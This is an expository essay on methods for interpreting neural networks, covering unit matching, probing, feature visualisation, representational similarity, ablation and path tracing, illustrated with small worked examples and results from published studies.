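A better score would not remove the main difficulty, which is easier to see in a network small enough to know completely. Its inputs are a and b, which stand for two edges that form a corner when both are present, and t, which stands for a texture. Each is 1 if present and 0 if absent. There are three units and an output:

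h₁ = max(0, a + b − 1)

h₂ = max(0, a + b − 1)

h₃ = t

y = h₁

| Picture | a | b | t | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One edge | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The other edge | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Textured corner | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Plain corner | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Texture only | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

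Suppose a researcher's collection contains only the first four pictures, so the texture appears exactly when both edges do. All three units correlate perfectly with "corner" and with the output. But setting h₁ to 0 eliminates the output, while setting h₂ or h₃ to 0 has no effect on it.

Unit h₃ matches because the stimuli are confounded, as they were with the red apples. The last two pictures in the table show this. If all eight combinations of a, b and t are equally common, the sensitivity of h₃ to corners falls from 1 to 0, even though the network has not changed.

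Confounds are harder to remove from real photographs. Airplanes tend to appear with runways or sky, so a unit could match airplanes partly because it responds to their surroundings. Neuroscientists who study how the brain represents number have a similar problem, because more dots usually cover a larger area. They design patterns in which number, size and spacing vary as independently as possible. Even so, Pohl and colleagues describe a continuing controversy over whether the parietal cortex represents number or some mixture of quantities, since in one study the number that an area responded to most strongly depended on the size of the items.

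No picture, however well chosen, could distinguish h₂ from h₁, because the two units compute the same function. They differ in their connections to the output, and a researcher can find this difference only by inspecting those connections or by changing the units' activity.

Even for h₁, the match does not show how the unit detects corners. A unit that multiplied a by b would give the same values for every picture in the table. It would differ from h₁ only when both edges were faint, much as the bar network and its rival formula differed only on grey pixels. Lyu and colleagues are right that dissection has this limit.

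### Information that a network does not use

Researchers often look for information in a whole layer instead of a single unit. In the method that *Probing Classifiers* (2021) describes, they run a trained network on many inputs, record the layer's activations, and train a second classifier, called a probe, to predict some property from them. If the probe does well, they conclude that the layer contains information about the property. But a probe trained on h₂ alone would detect corners perfectly, so a successful probe cannot show that the network uses that information.

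Most of the evidence on how often real networks carry unused information comes from language. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. For one experiment they kept only the 69,652 training pairs in which the main verbs of both sentences were in the past tense. Tense could not help with this task because it never varied. A probe could still recover the tense of new sentences from one of these networks with 82.8% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. The accuracy was 82.9% for the same kind of network trained on an equal number of ordinary pairs.

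Much of this information came from the networks' word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words, which had been learned in earlier training on other text. When Ravichander and colleagues started one network with random embeddings instead, accuracy on tense fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. That was still above chance, and it still differed little depending on whether tense had varied in training.

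They also built an artificial task in which the network had to classify whether two strings of letters began with the same letter. They inserted the letter c at random into half the strings as noise. A probe could still detect the c well above chance, though less well when the network's representation was smaller. Networks with spare capacity seem to keep information that the task doesn't require.

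This experiment shows that a probe can succeed on information that is useless for the task. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) took a more direct approach in *Amnesic Probing*. They removed properties such as part of speech from the internal activity of BERT, a language model, and measured the effect on its word predictions. How well a probe could recover a property was not correlated with how much the property mattered to the predictions. The warning still seems to be needed, since Hu and colleagues repeated it in 2026.

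### The list of concepts and the choice of axes

A dissection can only assign labels that are on its list. The 2020 list has 1,825 concepts, but only 335 are object classes, and most of its 1,452 parts are the top, bottom, left or right half of one of these objects. A unit that responds to an unlisted kind of curve will get the label of a listed concept that tends to contain such curves, or no label.

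*Network Dissection*, the first paper on the method, compared its labels with labels written by people. This version used pictures that people had labelled by hand, and highlighted the top 0.5% of activations. The network was AlexNet, an older convolutional network, trained on scenes. Raters looked at the patches that activated each unit most and judged whether a given phrase described most of them. In the last convolutional layer, they accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of the labels that other people had written. In the first layer, they accepted 37% and 82%. The automatic labels did worse there because the method's list of labels had too few colours and textures to describe what those units responded to. A person had described one unit as responding to horizontal lines, but the method labelled it "crosswalk". A crosswalk contains parallel lines, but the two labels lead to different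 predictions about whether the unit would respond to a picture of window blinds.

Matching one unit at a time also assumes that units are the right things to match. Suppose we replace h₁ and h₃ with two mixtures:

r₁ = (h₁ + h₃) / √2

r₂ = (h₃ − h₁) / √2

This rotates the axes by 45 degrees. The next layer can recover h₁ exactly as (r₁ − r₂) / √2, so the output is the same for every picture. But neither unit matches "corner" or "texture" cleanly, although the layer contains the same information as before.

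Bau and colleagues tried this on the 256 units of AlexNet's last convolutional layer. A random rotation reduced the number of distinct concepts that matched a unit by 80%, even though a network that undoes the rotation classifies every picture exactly as before. This is good evidence that the original units are special, since random mixtures of them would otherwise have matched about as many concepts. It also shows that interpretable units are not necessary for good performance. A network could encode a concept in a combination of units, and testing units one by one would miss it.

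### Pictures made to excite a unit

Feature visualisation doesn't need a list of concepts. It starts from random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to raise a chosen unit's activation. The result may look like feathers, dog faces or an arch, and researchers take it as a picture of what the unit detects.

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that such a picture can be completely unrelated to what a unit does with photographs. They started with a unit F that responds to feathers and a unit D that responds to doughnuts. They added a small classifier, E, which gives 1 for photographs and 0 for the artificial pictures that arise during visualisation. With a large constant k, their circuit works like this:

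B = max(0, D − kE)

C = max(0, F − k(1 − E))

A = B + C

For a photograph, E is 1, so B is 0 and A responds to feathers. During visualisation, E is 0, so C is 0 and the procedure produces a picture of a doughnut. When they scrambled the visualisations of an entire final layer this way, the network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. With a different trick, they made the visualisations of all 512 units in a layer of another network nearly identical without reducing its accuracy.

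Ordinary networks are unlikely to contain such a circuit, but they might still process visualisations and photographs differently. Geirhos and colleagues checked this in an unmodified Inception network. They took visualisations of its output units, each of which stands for one known class, and compared the activity they caused with the activity caused by photographs. In the first two thirds of the layers, the activity for a visualisation resembled the activity for photographs of its class only about as much as the activity for photographs of unrelated classes did. The similarity rose only in the last third. These results concern one network and one visualisation method, but they count against using visualisations to explain how the network classifies photographs.

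At best, a visualisation finds the input that excites a unit most, from which we can infer little about the unit's response to other inputs. For example, h₁ and a unit that computes 0.9a + 0.1b both reach their maximum value of 1 when both edges are present, so both would yield a picture of a corner. But if only the first edge is present, h₁ gives 0 and the other unit gives 0.9. Geirhos and colleagues prove a general result for cases where we don't already know a great deal about the function a unit computes. Even if we know its most and least exciting inputs exactly, and its values for them, we cannot be sure of predicting its other responses any better than by always guessing the value halfway between those two. They recommend using visualisations to explore rather than to confirm, and always alongside other methods.

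### Comparing whole layers

A network's units do not correspond one to one with neurons, so researchers who compare networks with brains often use representational similarity analysis, which doesn't require matching them. For each pair of pictures, the researcher calculates how different the patterns of activity are across a layer, and puts the results in a table. The researcher then makes the same kind of table for a brain region, using scans of a person looking at the same pictures. If the two tables are similar, pictures that produce similar activity in the layer also tend to produce similar activity in the region.

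Even a perfect match does not identify the mechanism. In the small example, one layer could contain only h₁ and another only h₃. On the first four pictures, both tables have a difference of 0 between any two of the first three pictures, and 1 between each of these and the textured corner. The tables are identical, although one layer responds to corners and the other to texture.

Grujičić (2024), in *Deep convolutional neural networks are not mechanistic explanations of object recognition*, argues that this happens with real networks. People recognise objects mainly by shape, while many convolutional networks rely on texture. Yet on this analysis, the activity of such networks can resemble that of the human inferior temporal cortex. Objects with similar shapes often have similar textures as well, so a system that tracks texture can group pictures in much the same way as one that tracks shape.

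The result also depends on how one measures difference. Suppose three units give the pattern 1, 2, 3 for one picture and 2, 4, 6 for another. The patterns are perfectly correlated, so their difference is zero by that measure, but the Euclidean distance between them is about 3.7. Choosing between the measures means taking a position on whether the overall strength of a response matters to the layers that receive it, and Grujičić points out that researchers seldom test this. In a study of how a face-selective brain region responds to heads at different angles, correlation favoured one hypothesis about the neurons' tuning, while Euclidean distance did not distinguish it from its rival.

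Grujičić argues against the claim that these networks explain human vision. The argument shows that similarity tables are weak evidence about mechanisms in either system, but it doesn't show that a network's own mechanism is impossible to discover. As one remedy, Grujičić suggests checking whether networks that look alike on a given measure also make the same mistakes.

Prince, Alvarez and Konkle, in *Representation with a capital 'R'*, found a related problem with models that predict brain activity from a network's units. They used two statistical methods to predict one person's responses in a face-selective region from the same layer of AlexNet, and the two did about equally well. They then removed the 1% of units that each method had weighted most heavily and measured which ImageNet classes AlexNet got worse at. The two patterns of damage correlated at only 0.149, so the methods had given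 the most weight to units with quite different effects on recognition.

### What turns a match into a representation

Matching is still useful for deciding what to test. Pairing 512 units with 1,825 concepts gives 934,400 possible matches. Bau and colleagues used their labels to choose which units to test, then switched units off to see which scenes the network could no longer recognise. With well-chosen pictures, correlation can also rule out candidates, as it does h₃, but it is less reliable when features interact. For example, a unit that responds when exactly one of two edges is present can carry information about the pair while carrying none about either edge separately.

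Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, sets out what one has to add to a match before saying that a network represents a property. There are three conditions:

- **Information.** The activity carries information about the property.
- **Use.** The network uses that information to perform its task.
- **Misrepresentation.** The activity can be wrong about the property.

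If a probe succeeds on new inputs, that is enough to show that the network's activity carries information about a property. To test whether the network uses that information, Harding proposes changing the activity so that every plausible probe for the property becomes less certain, while the answers of probes for other properties barely change. If the network uses the information, its performance should then get worse in a way that fits the property. Suppose a language model has to continue "the man with the children", and gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. If the change removes information about whether the subject is singular, the two probabilities should move towards 50% each. A switch to "was" would also make the model worse at the task, but it wouldn't suggest that the model had been using that information.

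A test for misrepresentation instead checks whether correcting the network's activity improves its output. Suppose a model wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that it has taken "waltzes" for a verb. If the suspicion is right, changing the activity so that probes classify "waltzes" as a noun should make the model more likely to accept the sentence. In the small network, a shadow that looks like a second edge would make h₁ and h₂ equal to 1 when there is no corner. Resetting h₁ to 0 corrects the output, but resetting h₂ doesn't change it, because the network never uses h₂.

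Philosophers do not all accept the third condition. *Representation in large language models* (2025) has a nearly identical information condition and conditions closely related to use, but it leaves out misrepresentation, arguing that representation and misrepresentation explain nothing by themselves. Since both accounts require more than information, matching a unit to a stimulus does not establish a mechanism on either one.

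In practice, it is hard to remove one property without disturbing others. Nobody can train a probe for every property that a change might disturb, and some properties overlap so much that no change will separate them. Harding accepts that experiments can only approximate the ideal, and recommends comparing the effect of a targeted change with that of random changes of the same size, as Elazar and colleagues did.

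Unit 150 meets the information condition because its activity predicts airplanes even in pictures from a different collection. To show that the network uses this information, someone would have to change the unit's activity and find that the network got worse at recognizing scenes where airplanes matter, such as airfields, and not just worse at everything.

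## What does switching units off add, and when does it mislead?

Suppose a unit in a scene classifier responds to snow. To find out whether the network uses that response, a researcher can set the unit's output to zero, run the network again and see which scenes it now gets wrong. Unlike matching a unit's responses to stimuli, this procedure, called ablation, tests the unit's effect by changing the network. But the early results seemed to contradict one another, and for several reasons an ablation can make a unit that matters look unimportant or one that doesn't matter look important.

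### Ski resorts without snow

Bau and colleagues ablated units in the last convolutional layer of the VGG-16 scene classifier they had dissected, forcing the units to output zero on every picture. Without retraining the network, they then measured how well it distinguished one kind of scene from all the others, using balanced accuracy, for which guessing gives 50%.

For ski resorts, they ranked the 512 units by how much damage each did when removed alone. The four most damaging units matched snow, mountains, houses and trees. They did the ranking on training pictures and then removed whole groups of units and tested the network on new ones:

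| Units removed | Ski resorts against all other scenes | Choosing among all 365 scenes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 4 most important | 64.0% | not given |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The other 492 | 77.7% | 2.1% |
| (Guessing) | 50% | 0.27% |

If the network almost never mistakes another scene for a ski resort, a balanced accuracy of 81.4% means it recognises about 63% of ski resorts. On the same assumption, removing 4 units reduces this to about 28%, and removing 20 reduces it to about 7%. When Bau and colleagues repeated the experiment for each of the 365 scenes, removing the 20 most important units left an average accuracy of 53.0%, while removing the other 492 instead lowered average accuracy by only 3.6 points.

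This partly answers the charge by Lyu and colleagues that unit analysis is merely statistical. The photographs were the same before and after the units were switched off, so a confound in them can't explain the loss of accuracy. The units are causally relevant to recognising ski resorts.

However, Bau and colleagues chose these units by how much switching them off hurt the recognition of ski resorts, and looked at their labels afterwards. So the experiment shows that a unit labelled "snow" matters for ski resorts, but not that it matters *because* it detects snow. The 20 units also matter for other scenes. If the network had misclassified every ski resort and made no other new errors, its accuracy over all scenes would have fallen by at most 1/365, or 0.27 percentage points. It fell by 0.7, so more than half of the loss was in other scenes. This fits another of their findings, that the units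 that best matched concepts tended to be important for many scenes, while units that were important for one scene or none matched less well.

### Removing trees and adding doors

Bau and colleagues could test the labels more directly in a network that generates pictures, trained on photographs of churches. They picked the 20 units in one layer that best matched trees and switched them off. Over 10,000 generated pictures, the area covered by trees fell by 53.3%. The buildings stayed, and the generator filled in walls and windows where trees had hidden them. The label used to choose the units therefore correctly predicted what would disappear. Almost half of the tree area remained, though, so other units must also contribute to trees.

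They also forced 20 door units to high values at chosen positions. A door usually appeared if the position was on a building, especially over an existing window, and the door's size and style suited the building. In the sky or on a tree, the same change almost never produced a door. The units' effect depends on what the rest of the network is doing at that position, so "these units draw doors" is too simple a description.

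AlKhamissi, Mehrer and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model*, report similar two-way control over perception. Their network takes pictures, sound and text, and they trained it so that units with similar responses lie close together on a simulated sheet of cortex. Suppressing a cluster of units selectively impaired the matching kind of perception, and activating the cluster biased that perception. These results are good evidence that the clusters are causally relevant, but ordinary networks have no training objective that groups similar units into clusters.

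### Are selective units more important?

Two years before the ski resort experiment, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, had reached what looked like the opposite conclusion. They measured each unit's selectivity for classes as

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is the unit's average activity for its favourite class and μ_rest is its average activity for all the others. A unit that averages 3 for dogs and 1 for everything else has a selectivity of 0.5. A unit that responds equally to every class has 0, and one that responds to a single class has 1.

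Morcos and colleagues then ablated units one at a time in three networks and measured how much the error on test pictures rose. If selective units contribute most to a network's performance, removing them should raise the error most. In a small network that reads handwritten digits, the correlation between a unit's selectivity and the rise in error was only 0.095. In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, it was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to do less harm. In a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet, removing selective units was again no more harmful than removing unselective ones. They concluded that studying highly selective units may be a misleading way to understand a network.

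Most of the negative correlation came from the early layers. An edge filter near the input responds to pictures of every class, so its selectivity is close to 0, but every later layer depends on it. In the later layers, a unit's selectivity was unrelated to the harm done by switching it off.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues showed in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) that much of the disagreement was about what to measure. They trained AlexNet on the same 365 kinds of scene, then removed a unit that responds to beds. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 points and on bedrooms by 15. A loss of 23 points in one class out of 365 lowers overall accuracy by only 0.06 points, and a few classes improve slightly when a unit is removed, which offsets part of the loss.

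The bed unit was fairly typical. For more than half of the units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points. The largest of 365 changes will always look more dramatic than the average, so Zhou and colleagues also tried removing random mixtures of units instead of single units, and the damage to the worst-hit class was smaller. Removing the five units that mattered most for a class lowered accuracy on that class by about 28 points, while removing random units made almost no difference.

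They also confirmed the finding of Morcos and colleagues that removing selective units does less damage to overall accuracy than removing less selective ones. But the more selective a unit was, the more its removal damaged accuracy on the worst-hit class. The concepts a unit matched helped to predict which class that would be. A simple classifier trained on units from three networks picked the right class for 39% of units in two others, compared with 0.27% for a random guess among the 365 classes.

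### Training a network to be less selective

Neither study shows whether a network *needs* selective units, since an ablation removes a unit from a network that training has already built around it. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, therefore changed the training itself. Training normally reduces a number called the loss, which measures how wrong the network's answers are. They added a term to it:

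loss = classification error − α × (average selectivity of the units)

When α is negative, selectivity raises the loss and training pushes it down. When α is positive, training pushes selectivity up.

In an 18-layer network trained on a smaller version of ImageNet, lowering the average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 raised test accuracy from 51.57% to 53.60%. At a selectivity of 0.12, accuracy was about the same as at 0.35, and it fell steadily as selectivity dropped below 0.10. In a network similar to VGG-16, trained on CIFAR-10, cutting selectivity to a fifth of its original value lowered accuracy by only half a percentage point. Even small increases in selectivity lowered accuracy, and with a large enough α the accuracy of the 18-layer network fell to about 25%.

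A network could satisfy the new term by mixing its units so that each looked unselective while combinations of them stayed selective. But the most selective combinations Leavitt and Morcos could find had also become less selective.

This is strong evidence that networks can classify pictures well with little class selectivity in their units, but weak evidence about whether a network that does have selective units relies on them, because training with the new loss produces a network with different weights. Class selectivity is also different from responding to a part or a material such as snow, and Morcos and colleagues say they did not test whether their results extend to such features.

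Hu and colleagues claim that a unit's selectivity is a poor predictor of its importance for a task. They cite the 2018 study by Morcos and colleagues and a conference abstract, Dipani and Ratan Murty's *Category-selectivity in ANNs differs systematically from human fMRI responses* (2026). Dipani and Ratan Murty searched 35 networks for units selective for categories such as faces, scenes, bodies and words, using the pictures that neuroscientists use to find brain regions selective for those categories in people. In lesion tests, these units proved neither necessary nor sufficient for predicting activity in the matching regions of the human brain. This counts against treating the units as models of those regions. It doesn't support the claim about task importance, because the abstract reports no test of whether the networks got worse at recognising anything.

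### When nothing happens

It's tempting to conclude from a harmless ablation that the unit does nothing. Take the two identical corner detectors from the previous section, h₁ and h₂, and connect them to the output in three different ways. When a corner is present, both units are 1, and the output y is:

| Connection to the output | Nothing removed | h₁ removed | h₂ removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
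| y = h₁ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| y = min(1, h₁ + h₂) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| y = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the second row, removing either unit alone changes nothing, although the network relies entirely on these two units to detect corners. Testing units one at a time would therefore wrongly suggest that neither matters. Testing every pair in a layer of 512 units would take 130,816 ablations, and would still miss the detectors if there were a third copy.

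Leavitt and Morcos warn that this redundancy can make single-unit ablation misleading. The redundancy also affects the evidence on selectivity. According to *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), researchers who repeated the single-unit test reproduced the result of Morcos and colleagues, but when they removed many units together, selectivity appeared mildly beneficial. Oskin (2026), in *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer*, describes the same pattern in a small language model with units designed to be readable. The network uses the features these units track, even though each unit is redundant by itself.

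The amount of redundancy in a network depends on how it was trained. Zhou and colleagues trained a version of AlexNet with dropout, which randomly switched off half the units in its last convolutional layer at each training step. This spread the information about each class across many units, so removing any one of them did far less damage, although the network's overall accuracy on the same task was only two points lower. Morcos and colleagues found that networks forced to memorise shuffled labels were more fragile under ablation than networks that had learned real ones.

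The ski resort experiment includes a partial check for redundancy. It ranked units by ablating them one at a time, so pairs of duplicates could have ended up among the 492 "least important" units. If recognizing ski resorts had depended on such pairs, removing all 492 units together would have done serious damage, but it lowered accuracy by only 3.7 points.

A later layer can also make up for a missing unit, even if the unit has no duplicate. Suppose c is 1 when some other sign of a corner, such as a shadow, is present, and a later unit k steps in only when h₁ fails:

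k = max(0, c − h₁)

y = h₁ + k

For a corner with a shadow, h₁ is 1, k is 0 and the output is 1. If we remove h₁, k rises to 1 and the output is still 1. A recording of k made before the removal would show no activity for this picture. The compensation that Hu and colleagues describe in language models also varies from input to input, so the average effect of removing a part can underestimate what that part normally contributes.

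Retraining after an ablation tests whether the network can learn to do without the part, and it often can. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) reports that a network that had lost about 80% of the filters in its most important layers could still recover to within four percentage points of its original performance. In *Are the High-Weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* (2026), Chen, Yin and colleagues ran similar tests on single weights instead of whole units. When they removed the largest 10% of weights and retrained, accuracy stayed 10 to 20% below its original level. Nearly all the permanent damage came from a narrow band around the largest 0.1%, and the network recovered almost fully from losing the other large weights. They warn that a weight can be important in one sense and not in another, so they keep the results of their different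 tests separate.

### When too much happens

Ablation can also cause errors that have little to do with the unit's own function. The previous section mixed a corner unit h₁ and a texture unit h₃ into two new units, r₁ and r₂, from which the next layer could recover both features exactly. If we set r₁ to zero and show the network a plain corner, the next layer recovers 0.5 for "corner" and −0.5 for "texture", instead of 1 and 0. For texture alone, it recovers −0.5 and 0.5 instead of 0 and 1. If we instead remove the combination (r₁ − r₂)/√2, the corner disappears and the texture is unchanged. From ablating r₁ alone, we might wrongly conclude that the network handles corners and textures together.

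Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, found this in trained networks. They looked for a double dissociation, in which one injury impairs one ability and spares another, and a second injury does the reverse. Neuroscientists treat this as the best evidence that two abilities are separate. The networks had learned 11 simple tasks, such as responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus or reporting which of two stimuli was stronger.

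Removing selected units separated these two tasks well, with a score of 0.59, in networks whose units used a smooth version of the rectifier. In networks whose units used tanh, a function that levels off at both ends, the score was 0.00 because the collateral damage outweighed any selective effect. But when Saha and colleagues removed combinations of units from the same tanh networks, the score rose to 0.37 for combinations at right angles to one another and 0.47 without that restriction. The tasks were therefore separable in the tanh networks too, but removing single units could not show this because the tasks relied on different combinations of units rather than different individual units.

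The value that replaces a unit's output matters as well. Suppose a unit h is 5 on pictures without a certain feature and 6 on pictures with it, and a later unit computes

w = max(0, h + g − 5)

where g is 1 when some quite different feature is present and 0 otherwise. If we set h to zero, w is 0 whatever the value of g. The ablation has wiped out information about g, which h never carried, because the later unit relied on h being at least 5. Holding h at its average would have avoided this.

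Morcos and colleagues found that, in networks trained on CIFAR-10, setting units to zero did significantly less damage than setting them to their average. A likely reason is that units with a rectifier are often at zero anyway. If a snow unit is at 0 in nine pictures out of ten and at 10 in the tenth, its average is 1. The unit may never take that value on a real picture, and holding it there is like adding a little snow to every picture. Neither choice is right for all units, so it is worth checking in each case whether the experiment meets Craver and colleagues' matching condition, that the values an experimenter forces on a part should overlap with its normal ones. This condition is hardest to meet when many units are switched off at once. With 492 of 512 units at zero, the layers that follow receive a pattern unlike anything in training, yet surprisingly, they can still pick out ski resorts.

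### Donkey Kong transistors

We can test how far to trust these methods by trying them on a machine that people already understand. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, did this with the MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. Enthusiasts had photographed the chip under a microscope and mapped the connections between its roughly 3,500 transistors accurately enough to simulate it running old video games. Jonas and Kording treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as behaviours of an animal, and studied the chip as neuroscientists study a brain.

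For the lesion study, they jammed one transistor at a time in the "on" position and checked whether the chip still drew the first frame of each game. Jamming made no difference for 1,565 transistors. Another 1,560 stopped all three games when jammed, 200 stopped two, and 186 stopped only one. By the usual logic of lesion studies, some of those 186 would count as Donkey Kong transistors and others as Space Invaders transistors.

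Jonas and Kording call this conclusion "grossly misleading". Transistors carry out simple operations, such as parts of an addition, which any program may need. A transistor that only Donkey Kong requires presumably helps carry out an operation that the other two games didn't happen to use while starting up, and a fourth game might use it.

Tuning curves did no better. Jonas and Kording plotted how often each transistor switched on against the brightness of the pixel the chip had most recently displayed. A few transistors were strongly tuned, some with a single peak like a visual neuron's. But none of the five they show is directly related to the pixel's brightness. The tuning probably arose because brightness and activity both changed from one stage of the game to another, the same confound as in the red apples example.

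They knew what a good explanation of the chip would look like. The chip fetches an instruction from memory and decodes it into signals that switch other parts on and off. These signals might make the arithmetic unit add the contents of two registers (small stores that hold one number each) and save the result. The arithmetic unit contains adders, the adders consist of logic gates, and each gate is a handful of transistors. None of their analyses recovered this hierarchy, although some found real pieces of it, such as the signal for the chip's clock. The complete wiring diagram didn't lead them to it either. An algorithm sorted the transistors into types by their connections, but the chip has only one physical type of transistor. This is a reason to doubt that following connections is enough by itself.

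Jonas and Kording agree that one should be cautious about generalising from a microprocessor to a brain, but point out that the chip ought to be the easier case because it is smaller, has no randomness and is open to any experiment. Stanford's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* is more hopeful about the chip, arguing that researchers could describe what each module does and use the wiring to combine the descriptions into an account that would satisfy an engineer. It is less hopeful about the brain, because nobody knows what the brain's modules are or whether it has that kind of hierarchy at all.

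Ablation suits image classifiers better than it suits the chip. The games are programs in memory, and the same transistors run all of them. A classifier has no separate program. Its weights hold everything it learned in training, so a unit can specialise in snow. Bau and colleagues also used a finer measure, accuracy on 365 scenes, whereas Jonas and Kording recorded only whether each of three games started. Jonas and Kording say they would have learned much more from lesions if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation, or had known to look for an adder.

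### What the damage leaves open

A good set of ablations can narrow down what a unit does. When Zhou and colleagues removed one unit from an ImageNet network, its recognition of ambulances, tow trucks and pop bottles suffered most. These objects have little in common, but they often carry lettering, and the pictures that activated the unit most strongly showed trade signs on a white background. Both results suggest that the unit responds to lettering, and together they are more convincing than either alone.

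Still, more than one operation would produce this pattern. The unit might respond to the shapes of letters, to any fine dark marks on white, or to a patch of red next to a patch of white. The snow unit might detect the texture of snow, a bright area at the bottom of the picture, or the outline of a white peak. Any of these would make the unit causally relevant to recognizing ski resorts, and removing it could lower performance by the same number of points. But the network would be using shape only if a unit detected the shapes of letters or the outline of a peak.

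## What does tracing pathways through the network add?

Ablation does not settle what the snow unit detects. The answer should be in the connections between the pixels and the unit, so Lyu and colleagues want to trace pixels through the filters. Tracing has an exact mathematical basis in networks built from rectifiers, so we can work out what it captures and what it leaves out.

### The output as a sum over paths

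We can write the rectifier as multiplication by a gate g, which is 1 if the unit's total z is positive and 0 otherwise:

max(0, z) = g × z

Take a network with one hidden layer, where wᵢⱼ is the weight from input i to unit j, bⱼ is the unit's bias, vⱼ is the weight from unit j to the output, and c is the output's bias. If we replace each rectifier with its gate and multiply out the brackets, we get

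y = Σᵢⱼ xᵢ wᵢⱼ gⱼ vⱼ + Σⱼ bⱼ gⱼ vⱼ + c

Each term in the first sum belongs to one path from an input to the output. A path contributes its input multiplied by all the weights along it if every gate on the way is open, and nothing otherwise. The second sum treats each bias as a path that starts at a hidden unit.

Lakshminarayanan and Singh (2020), in *Neural Path Features and Neural Path Kernel*, derive the same expansion for networks of any depth without biases. Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues (2024), in *A rescaling-invariant Lipschitz bound based on path-metrics for modern ReLU network parameterizations*, give a version that allows biases, pooling and connections that skip layers. This version covers VGG-16 but not the attention steps in transformers.

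The number of paths grows very quickly with depth. One of Lakshminarayanan and Singh's networks for reading digits has 784 inputs and four hidden layers of 128 units. It has about 150,000 weights, but 784 × 128⁴, or about 210 billion, paths lead to each output. That is too many to inspect one by one, but all the paths from one pixel can be added up quickly. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) explains that once the gates are fixed, the network is a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant. The combined contribution of a pixel's paths is then the pixel's value times the gradient, the rate at which the output changes with that pixel. Standard software computes this for every pixel at once.

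### Where the corner detector keeps its rule

The corner detector from the earlier sections, h = max(0, a + b − 1), shows what the sum leaves out. Here a and b are 1 when their edges are present, and the output equals h.

| Picture | From a | From b | Bias | Total | Gate | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both edges | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | open | 1 |
| First edge only | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | shut | 0 |

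When both edges are present, the paths from a and b contribute 1 each and the bias contributes −1, so the output is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. When only one is present, the gate is shut and no path contributes.

In a unit that only adds, s = max(0, a + b), the paths from a and b also contribute 1 each for a picture with both edges. But unlike h, s also responds to a single edge. The bias and the gate make h require both edges, and no single path's score shows that requirement. To find it, we have to work out what opens the gate by looking at the unit's total before the rectifier and how that total changes from one picture to another.

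Methods that score only pixels leave out the bias. In the corner example, the pixel scores add up to 2 while the output is 1. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, proved that the input terms and the bias terms together recover the output exactly. They also proved that no map with one score per pixel can, in general, both account for the whole output and depend only on which linear function the network is currently applying. This is because a linear function of 1,000 pixels has 1,001 numbers, counting the constant. They found that, in practical networks, the constants from normalisation layers, which rescale activity between other layers, are often much larger than the ordinary biases.

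Path scores do have one clear advantage over single weights. If we double the bias and every weight leading into a unit, and halve every weight leading out of it, the network computes exactly the same function. This changes the individual weights and the unit's activity but, as Gonon and colleagues point out, not the product along each path. Unlike a large path product, a large weight may therefore result only from this kind of rescaling and mean very little for what the network computes.

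### How much of the learning is in the gates?

Lakshminarayanan and Singh tested how much the gates matter in trained networks by separating them from the weights. They used two copies of a network. The first determined which gates were open for each picture, and the second used those gates with its own weights.

In one experiment, they took the gates from a fully trained network, gave the second copy random weights, and trained only those weights. The second copy reached 79.68% accuracy on CIFAR-10, against 80.32% for the ordinary network. When the gates came from an untrained network, accuracy was only about 67%. They concluded that almost all the useful information a network learns is in its gates.

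That conclusion is stronger than some of the paper's results support. With a slightly different network and training method, the ordinary version reached 67.0%, trained gates 63.1% and random gates 58.9%, so the trained gates closed only about half of the gap between random gates and the ordinary version. The second copy also had to learn a new set of weights before it could classify anything. Still, if we take a network's gates as given, our explanation leaves out much of what training produced.

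### Looking for the few routes that matter

Nobody can inspect billions of paths, so one approach is to look for a small part of the network that gives the same answer. Wang, Su and colleagues did this for VGG-16, one picture at a time, in *Interpret Neural Networks by Identifying Critical Data Routing Paths* (2018). They multiplied each unit's feature map by a control value that started at 1. Over 30 steps, they adjusted these values to push as many as possible to zero while keeping the network's class probabilities close to the originals. They kept the weights fixed and required the top prediction to stay the same.

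On average, the procedure kept 13.51% of the units. When units were removed greedily by the size of their weights or activity, the prediction changed with about 89% still in place. Wang and colleagues then did the reverse, switching off the top 1% of each picture's critical units in the full network. This was 0.13% of all units, or five or six feature maps, but accuracy fell by 33.84 percentage points from 70.79%. So the procedure finds units that the network relies on.

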